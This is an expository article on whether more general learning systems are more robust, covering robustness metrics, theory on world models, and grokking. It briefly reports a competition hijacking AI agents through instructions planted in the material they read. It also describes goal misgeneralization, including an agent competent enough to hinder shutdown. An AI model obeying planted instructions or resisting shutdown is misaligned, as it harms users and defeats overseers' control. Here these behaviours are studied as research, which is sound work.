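# Are more general learning systems more robust?

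## What does it mean for a more general system to be more robust?

A learning system is a computer program that acquires its abilities from data or from trial and error, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Some learning systems do a single job, such as filtering spam, while others, such as the large language models behind current chatbots, do a very wide range of work. Both kinds encounter conditions their makers did not foresee, such as a dirty camera lens or a user trying to make the system misbehave. According to the hypothesis that general systems are more robust, a system that performs well across many tasks should keep more of its performance under such conditions than a system made for one task.

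*Generality* here means how wide a range of tasks or environments a system performs well in. A *perturbation* is a change to the system's inputs, surroundings or internal parts that its training did not specifically prepare it for. *Robustness* is how much of its performance the system keeps under a stated kind of perturbation.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported that people in AI safety had often assumed systems would become robust to deliberate attack on their own as they grew more capable and general. FAR.AI doubted this, partly because its researchers had found ways to beat superhuman Go programs. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recalled a similar hope that once models became a bit smarter, they would understand their situation well enough that nobody could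 talk them into harmful answers. AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it might have expected more generally capable systems to resist attacks better even without added safeguards, but that its tests had not yet given strong evidence of this.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) conclude that intuitive arguments alone cannot settle whether more general systems are more robust, and that measurement is needed. One argument that they are is that a system that resists perturbations must represent its subject well, good representations let it handle harder cases, and handling harder cases is the essence of intelligence. On this view, a real superintelligence would surely not be fooled by a few altered pixels. On the other side, humans are intelligent and still see optical illusions, and tolerating poison well does not make a person more intelligent.

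The hypothesis also has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is a correlation, in which the more general systems among those people build tend to be more robust. That could be true merely because general systems receive more data and more care. A causal version is that making a system more general, while changing nothing else, would make it more robust. The strongest version is that generality is sufficient for robustness, so nobody would need to work on robustness separately. FAR.AI attributed roughly this assumption to the safety community. It left open a variant in which systems that are both general and at human level are naturally robust, even if neither property is enough alone.

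### What is it that is general?

A training procedure can be general even if every system it produces is narrow. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts Deep Blue, a chess computer that could play no other board game, with AlphaGo, a program that mastered Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. The training method carried over between games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and the network that had learned Go could not play chess.

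The hypothesis is mainly about the *learned algorithm*, the procedure that a trained network carries out. The same training procedure can produce very different learned algorithms. For example, an agent trained on video game levels with too little variety tends to memorise a sequence of moves that works only on those levels. An agent trained on more varied levels is more likely to learn to respond to obstacles as they appear. Both agents may score perfectly on the levels they trained on. Two general systems from different laboratories may also run different learned algorithms, and if many general algorithms exist, one system's robustness is only weak evidence of another's.

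A learned algorithm can be general in several ways. It may perform many tasks it was trained on. These could be separate skills, each as brittle as a specialist's, in which case it is hard to see why breadth would make the system more robust. A system may instead succeed at tasks that were absent from its training, which was the aim for agents in XLand, DeepMind's large space of simulated games. Or it may learn new tasks quickly, from a few examples or attempts. A quick learner might do badly when conditions first change and recover soon after, so whether it counts as robust depends on when testers measure its performance.

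A system can score highly without being general. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, observed that researchers were building benchmarks with more and more tasks to discourage specialisation, but that it remained unclear whether the best-performing methods were the most general. Much of the evidence on robustness uses capability or size as a stand-in for generality, so it may not show how generality itself affects robustness.

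Under some definitions of generality, the hypothesis risks being trivially true. The AI researcher François Chollet describes broad generalisation as "adaptation to unknown unknowns across a broad category of related tasks" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025). The standard illustration is Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Any machine that passes is robust to changes of kitchen, because the test requires it. To evaluate the hypothesis, researchers have to measure generality on one set of tasks and robustness on perturbations that were not part of that measurement.

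### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a system "robust" is incomplete unless we specify what should stay stable, what changes, over what range, and how much loss is tolerable. Their running example is a network that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. Its diagnostic accuracy should stay stable when, for example, it is used with other X-ray machines, and the tolerable loss is small because the network supports medical decisions.

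Four kinds of change matter most for the hypothesis. *Random noise* is undirected change, such as static in a picture. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used, such as new patients or new lighting. An *adversarial attack* is a change that someone finds by searching for what makes the system fail. *Internal damage* alters the system itself, for instance by deleting some of a network's units or changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that one formal definition can also cover damage. It requires the same behaviour on all similar pairs of weights and input, whereas the usual definition varies only the input.

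An attack can look exactly like noise but have a much larger effect. In slides by Mądry, in *Robust ML*, two pictures differ by a faint pattern, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength. A classifier labels one picture an airplane with 91% confidence and the other a radiator with 99%. The pattern is marked "NOT random", and a simple classifier shows why this matters. Suppose it multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and every weight has the same size c. Now change each input value by a small amount ε. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about εc√n. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signs so that every change moves the total in the same direction. The total then moves by εcn, which is √n times as far. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the attack has about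 388 times the effect of noise of the same strength. Real networks are more complicated, but they also have directions in which a small change to the input has a large effect on the output, and random noise rarely lies along them.

A network can tolerate noise in its inputs and still fail under distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote cite a network that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays by relying on incidental details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. A little graininess would leave the hooks visible and the diagnosis unchanged, but the network would lose that cue at a hospital whose images have no hooks. A network might also pass every test that changes its inputs, yet fail when a single internal unit is deleted, because that unit carries an essential signal.

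Studies of image classifiers show that robustness to one kind of change can't be taken as evidence of robustness to others. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, which included noise, blur, simulated fog and attacks, was at best a weak guide to robustness on photographs that differed from the training set in natural ways. Ren and colleagues found an even sharper split among 63 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had a rank correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on difficult but unaltered photographs, but −41.8% with resistance to an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step. All of these classifiers are narrow systems, so the results don't directly show how breadth affects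 robustness.

### Keeping score

Suppose a narrow system scores 95 out of 100 under normal conditions and 57 under some perturbation, while a general system scores 80 and 68. The general system has the higher absolute score under the perturbation, and it also retains a larger share of its normal score, 85% against 60%. The narrow system is still the better choice if conditions are sure to stay normal.

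The system that performs best under a shift may not be the one that retains the largest proportion of its original performance. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one classifier falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate under the shift, although it loses nearly three times as many points. A bad system can also retain a high proportion of its performance. By the definition in the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a model that performs very poorly both with and without the shift still counts as robust, because its performance is consistent.

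Taori and colleagues were after something else that both measures miss. Classifiers with higher accuracy on the standard test also tend to have higher accuracy under a natural shift, so regularly that a fitted line often predicts one from the other. A more skilled system will therefore look more robust even if there is nothing special about how it handles change. Their remedy is *effective robustness*, the accuracy under a shift beyond what normal accuracy would predict:

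ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

Here a₁ is the system's accuracy under normal conditions, a₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(a₁) is the accuracy under the shift of ordinary models that start from a₁. Suppose ordinary models lose 15 points. A model that starts at 80 should fall to 65. If it falls only to 72, it has 7 points of effective robustness. A model that falls from 95 to 80 has none, even though 80 is higher than 72. In practice the expected loss varies with starting accuracy, and Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a line to the accuracies of many ordinary models on a logarithmic scale.

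A system can have a high ρ and still be a poor choice. On one set of video frames, classifiers trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But among ResNet-50 networks, a common design, those trained this way were on average 8.5 points *less* accurate on the same frames than those trained without it. The training had reduced their accuracy on the standard test, which lowered the accuracy expected of them on the frames, and they exceeded that lower expectation.

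### A fair comparison

A proper test of the hypothesis would subject a broad system and a narrow one of comparable skill to the same perturbation, holding their data, size and training method fixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this standard on a neighbouring question, whether larger language models resist attacks better. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models share a consistent design and training, and range from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights. For each classification task, the researchers trained the models on 20,000 examples and then ran the same attacks. On spam detection, the smallest Pythia model began at 98% accuracy and the largest at 99%. The researchers counted only items a model had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid mistaking lack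 of skill for lack of robustness. Under these controls, greater size did not reliably protect models in either family. Among the Pythia models, it helped a great deal with judging film reviews and not at all with comparing the lengths of two words.

But these comparisons test the effect of size. Each model was a single-task classifier by the time the attacks began. A test of generality would have to vary the range of tasks while keeping size fixed, but developers of large models usually increase size, range of tasks and training data together.

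Data is probably the hardest factor to separate out. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the amount of training data from the same source does not change effective robustness. But in tests by Taori and colleagues, more diverse data was the only remedy that helped against several natural shifts. A broad model may therefore do well under "changed" conditions because its training data already contained them, which would make them hardly a perturbation for that model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses a related difficulty in choosing a baseline, which is that ImageNet photographs are normal conditions for a model trained on ImageNet but already a shift for a model trained on another collection.

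Differences in training can hide an effect of capability on robustness as easily as they can create one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents with instructions planted in the material they read. Across all the models, more capable ones fell to somewhat fewer attacks, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Within Anthropic's Claude family, attack success fell as capability rose, from 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, but capability may help among models trained in similar ways, and the effect may be hidden when developers differ in how hard they work on defence.

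### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed treating the robustness of a system's capabilities and the robustness of its goal as two separate quantities. In an unfamiliar situation, a system may break, or it may keep working competently towards something its developers never intended. Performance on the intended goal is poor in both cases, so a single score is not enough to show whether the system has lost its skills or is using them towards the wrong goal.

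*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows the competent kind of failure in a simple video game called CoinRun. During training, the agent was rewarded only for getting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had led to the coin on every training level, and was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds to the definition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal.

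This is harmless in a game, but in general, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Mikulik describes a system capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down, and suggests that total confusion would be preferable for some systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how an improvement could make matters worse. Its example is an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of which outcomes are desirable. A better model of the world makes the agent less likely to blunder in new surroundings, but if its model of what is desirable is skewed, the better planning also makes it more efficient at reaching the wrong outcomes.

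So even if the hypothesis is right about competence, the result could be harmful. Langosco and colleagues list a training environment varied enough to produce robust skills as one of the preconditions for this kind of failure. CoinRun's training levels already varied, but not in where the coin was placed. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it.

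Diagnosis is harder outside such games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that pursuing a wrong goal in the real world may often lead to capability failures too, and Mikulik conceded that the two quantities had no obvious measure. A reader of Mikulik's note suggested inferring what reward the system seems to be pursuing from its behaviour in the new conditions, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward. If it needs a lot, the original system has kept much of its skill, whatever goal it now pursues.

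## Does theory say that generality requires robustness?

An early result that bears on the question is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby's subject was the regulator, meaning anything that tries to keep an outcome steady while disturbances push it about. A thermostat is one example, and a body that holds its temperature near 37 °C is another. The law rests on counting. Suppose ten disturbances can occur and the regulator has two responses. Suppose also that if the regulator always gives the same response, the ten disturbances lead to ten different outcomes. Any one outcome can then come from at most two disturbances, one for each response, so even a perfect regulator leaves at least five different outcomes. To hold the outcome at a single value, it needs ten responses. In general:

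number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The law sets only a minimum size for a system's repertoire, so the larger repertoire that a general system usually has doesn't guarantee robustness. A system may have a thousand responses and still pick the wrong one because it can't tell which disturbance has occurred. The responses also have to match the disturbances. A chatbot that writes in fifty languages has far more varied output than a spam filter, but that variety doesn't help it deal with an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The law also doesn't apply to disturbances that never reach the outcome, so a narrow system can be robust to them with hardly any variety. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of bite without a separate response to each, and an image classifier that ignores colour needs no response to changes of colour.

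In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem that people usually take to mean that any good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows much less. Under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic rule, which Conant and Ashby counted as the model. But that rule could prescribe the same action in every situation, and then it would hardly model the system. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that come closer to the popular reading, one about robust agents and one about general agents.

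### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes part of its surroundings, makes one decision and gets a score. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected score and the best expected score any policy could achieve. Someone then changes the surroundings, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or adding noise to it. The change can also be a random mixture of such changes.

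According to the theorem, if the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a complete causal model of everything that influences the score. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links.

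The proof works by finding the exact point at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, and an agent scores a point for guessing Y correctly. An experimenter wants to know p, the probability that Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1. The experimenter announces that X will be set to 1, and that Y will be forced to 0 with probability 1 − q and left alone otherwise. Y is then 1 with probability qp, so 1 is the better guess only when qp is above one half. As the experimenter raises q from 0 to 1, the agent's guess flips at q = 1/(2p). If it flips at 0.556, then p is 0.9. The experimenter has measured how strongly X affects Y from the agent's guesses alone. Repeating this with other variables, and working backwards from the score, gives every probability in the model.

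The theorem needs several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of its environment that determine its score, which is true of a program that labels scans but not of most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version in which the agent's actions do affect its environment. Some of the changes must also alter which policy is best, because otherwise an agent could be robust without learning anything. The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. No ordinary robustness test covers so much. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still learn part of the causal model.

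The agent also receives a description of each change. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises this as unnatural, since real agents have to find out about changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt answer that announced changes are easier to handle than unannounced ones, so any knowledge an agent needs to handle announced changes is also needed for unannounced ones. That is a good defence of the theorem, but it doesn't support the hypothesis, because an agent with a perfect causal model may still fail if it doesn't notice the change.

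A more basic problem is that this theorem shows that robustness implies knowledge, while the hypothesis needs an argument that being able to do many tasks implies robustness. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any other objective over the same variables. So an agent that is robust at one task, across enough changes, has the information it would need to do many tasks.

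### What a general agent must know

The 2025 theorem does assume a general agent. Its environment has a finite number of states, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. When the agent takes action a in state s, it lands in state s′ with a fixed probability P. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

The goals are instructions to reach certain states, either immediately or eventually. A goal can chain sub-goals that the agent must complete in order, and the number of sub-goals in the chain is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent counts as general if, on every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ)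 times the best achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, a general agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

For any such agent, the theorem provides a procedure that takes only the agent's choices and returns an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

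For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the bound at goal depth 5 is √(0.5 / 3.6), or about 0.37. This is weak, since guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be off by more than 0.5. At depth 50 the bound falls to about 0.11. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which need only reach a tenth of the best possible success rate, has a bound of 0.32 at depth 50 but 0.03 at depth 5,000.

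The bound is much looser, relative to P, for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, and with δ = 0.1 and n = 50 as before, the permitted error is 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the transition as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues observe that such an agent may never need to learn some low-probability transitions. This matters for robustness because a perturbation may be one of these rare events, or may make one common.

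Either-or goals reveal the probabilities. Suppose an action succeeds 30% of the time, and an agent must choose between two tasks that each involve trying the action ten times. The agent completes the first task if the action succeeds at most r times, and the second if it succeeds more than r times. Its first move commits it to one of them. Since every state is reachable and there is no deadline, the agent can always return to try the action again, so its chance of completing either task depends only on the action's success rate. With r = 2, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, so the agent should choose the second task. With r = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it should choose the first. An observer who sees the choice switch at r = 3 can estimate the probability as 3/10.

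An imperfect agent makes the switching point less sharp. With a failure rate of 0.4, an agent could choose either task at r = 2, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%. The observer could then estimate 0.2 or 0.3. Longer series of attempts narrow this range, so the error falls with depth. The procedure needs only a few such goals for each transition, so competence at relatively few, simple goals can imply enough information to plan for any goal in the same environment.

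Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. If every goal has to be met on the next step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from such an agent, however well it performs. So for the theorem to apply, the agent's goals must cover a broad range and also require several steps.

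Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour there, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, and the theorem guaranteed no useful bound on the error. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem. This suggests the result doesn't depend on agents being reliable at everything. But 20 states is tiny, and nobody has applied the procedure to a large modern system.

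A related calculation suggests that a narrow agent needs to know much less. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the information that the best policy for a single reward contains about the environment equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full world model would need a set of probabilities for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. A broader agent therefore does have to know more about its environment. This is probably the best support the theorems give the hypothesis, because an agent that knows how its environment works has knowledge to reason from in unfamiliar circumstances.

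The agent may not reason from that knowledge. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The Alignment Forum post raises the same limitation for the 2024 theorem, and calls the term "world model" misleading for something that an outsider reconstructs from behaviour. For example, an agent could be just a table that lists the right action for every goal in every situation. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the table, so the theorem would apply to this agent. But if someone then blocked a corridor, every entry that relied on the corridor would be wrong, and the agent would have no way to correct them.

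### Many goals in an unchanged world

*Task generalisation* is success at new goals in an environment whose workings stay the same, while *domain generalisation* is success when those workings change. Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and concluded that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than task generalisation.

The extra knowledge concerns causes. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, equally often, and agree 90% of the time. An agent that sees X and bets that Y is the same wins 90% of its bets. X might cause Y, or Y might cause X. Both possibilities produce identical data, so the same bets are best in either case as long as nothing changes. Now suppose someone starts to set X by tossing a coin. If X causes Y, the agent still wins 90% of its bets, but if Y was the cause, X no longer depends on Y and the agent wins only 50%.

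In that version of the example the agent could not have done better than 50% whatever it knew, because Y is itself a coin toss. Causal knowledge starts to pay off when Y is uneven. Let Y be 1 in 70% of cases, with X and Y still agreeing 90% of the time, and suppose again that someone sets X by a coin toss. The best bet now depends on which variable is the cause:

| What the agent does | Wins if X causes Y | Wins if Y causes X |
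|---|---|---|
| Bets that Y equals X | 87% | 50% |
| Always bets that Y is 1 | 58% | 70% |

No amount of data from before the change would tell the agent which row to choose.

The same thing can happen in the environments of the 2025 theorem. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and one influences the other at the same moment. The transition probabilities give the chance of every combination of X and Y after each action, which is all an agent needs to plan perfectly for every goal. But these probabilities generally don't show which variable is the cause. An agent could therefore succeed at every possible goal in this environment and still lack the causal knowledge it would need if someone interfered with X.

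Even perfect task generalisation, then, does not guarantee robustness to a changed environment, though some agents come closer to having both. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities already contain some causal information, since they record the effects of the agent's own actions. An agent that could set X itself would find out whether Y follows. An agent trained in many environments, with X behaving differently in each, would also have evidence about the direction of causation. Both agents would have learned about the change in question, or something close to it, during training. Generality across environments should therefore help with changed environments, rather than generality across goals in a single one.

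### Agents that can't see everything

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always sees the full state of its environment. Few real agents do, and Richens and colleagues left open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. Three papers from 2026 address that question.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) first extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. This extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or choice would reach one half while revealing nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, the bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem.

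Cifuentes then shows that the extended theorem still holds when the agent's view is partial, even if every state looks the same to it. This is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it means that an agent can know how a world works without being able to see it. The result holds partly because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts. Its only real decision is the opening choice between "at most r" and "more than r", and it needs the transition probability to make that choice. The goals also refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, the result would fail, because a completely blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing. Cifuentes adds that penalising slowness might also make the theorem false.

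Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses observable goals instead and explains why the original proof fails for them. If several hidden states look alike, the chance of completing a task is an average over all of them, and different hidden workings can produce the same average. Nayebi therefore asks what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. The agent bets on whether an event will occur if it carries out a given series of actions. If the event has an 80% chance, the wrong bet succeeds 20% of the time, which is a 75% loss relative to the right bet. An agent whose average loss on such bets is 7.5% makes the wrong bet at most a tenth of the time.

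An agent with low average losses must therefore distinguish in its memory between any two pasts that call for opposite and confident bets. If it treats them as the same, it has to lose in one case or the other. These results require good performance only on average, which is more realistic than a guarantee for every goal. But they don't give a full model, because an agent can bet correctly on everything above 50% without distinguishing a 60% chance from a 90% one. To recover the actual probabilities, the tester must also offer bets against lotteries with known odds.

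Nayebi's results also show a limit on any argument from general competence to robustness. An agent's performance can guarantee only that it makes the distinctions its tests reward. If no test depends on some feature of the world, an agent can ignore that feature and still score perfectly. Even a very general agent may then be entirely unprepared for a perturbation that involves it.

Neither Cifuentes nor Nayebi ran experiments. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must work out which environment they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same point, an agent that does well in both must have different memory contents when it reaches that point in each. They tested this in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its target is up or down, but in half the cases the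 up and down controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped.

An agent without memory reached the target in 19% of trials. It could have reached it in 50% by always choosing the same arm of the fork, but it received conflicting training signals and often failed to commit to either arm before time ran out. Agents with some memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of trials. A memoryless agent that received the environment's label always succeeded.

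The researchers could not tell from an agent's internal state which environment it was in when it first reached the fork. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, they could identify the environment from its memory with 97% to 100% accuracy. These agents recover from swapped controls by making a mistake and reacting to it, which works in a maze that allows second tries but would be little use where the first mistake is fatal. Both sets of controls also appeared throughout training, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on how the agents would handle a change that was new to them.

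The quality of the recovered world model was not closely related to success either. The agent that succeeded most often, at 88%, received its last few observations and actions along with the current observation. A predictor that the researchers fitted to its internal state got the next position at the fork wrong 33% of the time. For an agent with a learned memory, which succeeded in only 75% of trials, the predictor was wrong 17% of the time. The experiment was small, so this could be partly chance, but it suggests that an agent that holds more information about the world does not always perform better in it.

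### Tuned to expected disturbances

A theory from engineering and physics gives a reason to expect some capable systems to be fragile. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle introduced *highly optimised tolerance*, the idea that systems tuned to handle expected disturbances efficiently can become extremely sensitive to unexpected ones. They meant the idea to apply both to advanced technology and to living organisms, where natural selection does the tuning.

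Their main illustration is a model of forest fires. The forest is a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. When a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left, on average, after a spark. If trees grow at random, the forest can't be very dense, because once about 59% of the cells are full, the trees form a connected mass that spans the grid, and one spark can burn much of it. If a forester instead arranges the empty cells in lines as firebreaks, and places the breaks close together where sparks are common, the forest can be much denser and still lose few trees in a typical fire.

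The arrangement depends on where the forester expects sparks to land. Where sparks are rare, leaving large areas undivided is efficient. If the pattern of sparks changes, or a few trees grow across a firebreak, the losses can be enormous.

A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the effect. A forester can divide a forest of 1,000 trees into only four compartments. 90% of sparks land among 100 trees in the west, and the rest land among the other 900. The forester therefore makes two compartments of 50 trees in the west and two of 450 elsewhere. The average loss per spark is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 450, or 90 trees. Four equal compartments would lose 250 trees per spark. If the weather shifts so that 90% of sparks land outside the west, the tuned forest loses 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 450, or 410 trees on average, while the evenly divided forest still loses 250.

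Training resembles the forester's planning, since it adjusts a network to do well on the conditions in its data. If the analogy holds, a highly trained system should be very robust to conditions that were common in training, but could do worse than a cruder system under other conditions. More training alone would not help with those, and might make the system depend more heavily on conditions being like those in its training data.

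The implications for general systems are less clear, because the evenly divided forest is also a kind of generalist. It does worse than the tuned forest under expected conditions and better under unexpected ones. A system trained on a broad range of conditions might resemble the evenly divided forest, with no region left exposed. Or it might be finely tuned to a very long list of conditions and remain fragile to anything not on it. We can't tell which from this model, because its only disturbance is a spark, and the forester knows the odds of where it will land. For a truly novel disturbance, nobody has odds to plan with, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

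The argument also depends on scarcity. The forester has to leave some areas exposed because there are only four compartments. With a hundred, both foresters would lose few trees wherever the sparks fell. Larger networks have more capacity, so they may be able to protect themselves against rare conditions without giving up much on common ones. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner beats another on average across all conceivable problems. This rules out protection against every possible disturbance, but real disturbances are a small subset of those.

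Fragility of this kind depends partly on what the designer optimises. *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves the forest-fire model for a forester who especially dislikes large losses, instead of one who cares only about the average loss. This makes very large fires far less likely. But the forester still plans around known odds, so the design would protect against an unlucky spark more than against a change in the weather that altered those odds.

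## Does a small network become more robust when it learns a general algorithm?

Small networks allow a cleaner test of the hypothesis than large models, whose breadth usually grows along with their size and data. A small network may first memorise its training answers and later switch to a procedure that also works on new problems, while its size, design and training data stay the same. Researchers can perturb the network before and after the switch and compare the results. The tasks are also simple enough that researchers can sometimes work out which procedure the network is using. However, these procedures are general only in the sense that they cover every case of one task, or every task of one type.

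### From memorised sums to a procedure

In *Grokking* (2022), Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in most current language models, on simple mathematical operations. The networks often became accurate on unseen problems long after they reached perfect accuracy on the training problems. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly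 100%.

The researchers then worked out the procedure from the network's weights. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, and adds two numbers a and b by adding their angles. It gives each possible answer c a score for how well its angle matches the total:

score = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The right answer scores 1. With k = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, so the network could easily confuse the two. It avoids this by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and an answer off by one would total about −2. Some networks solve the same task with a different algorithm, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock".

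Nanda and colleagues tested their account by deleting frequencies from the network's internal signal. Deleting the five key frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. The general procedure therefore depends on a few components and tolerates the loss of almost everything else. This result comes from one very small network, and large networks may spread their abilities more widely.

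The switch is also less sudden than the jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorises the training sums, then gradually builds the circular procedure alongside the memorised answers, and finally loses those answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only in the last stage. A network can therefore contain a complete general procedure for a while and still fail on new sums, because the memorised answers interfere with it.

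### Why training ends up with the general procedure

It isn't obvious why further training should change a network that already answers every training sum correctly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation based on the efficiency of the network's *circuits*, the internal mechanisms that produce its outputs. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces confident answers with small weights. Training rewards a network for being more confident in correct answers, which usually takes larger weights, but many training set-ups also include *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of the weights. Together, these pressures gradually shift the network towards its more efficient circuits.

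A memorising circuit stores something for each training example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The circular procedure needs the same weights however many sums are in the training set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each memorised sum requires 1 unit of weight and the circular procedure requires 1,000 in total. Memorising then requires less weight than the circular procedure for 500 training sums and far more for 3,800. The *critical dataset size* is the number of training examples at which the two require the same weight, which is 1,000 here. Grokking occurs when the training set is larger than this and the general circuit is also slower to learn, so that the network memorises first and switches later.

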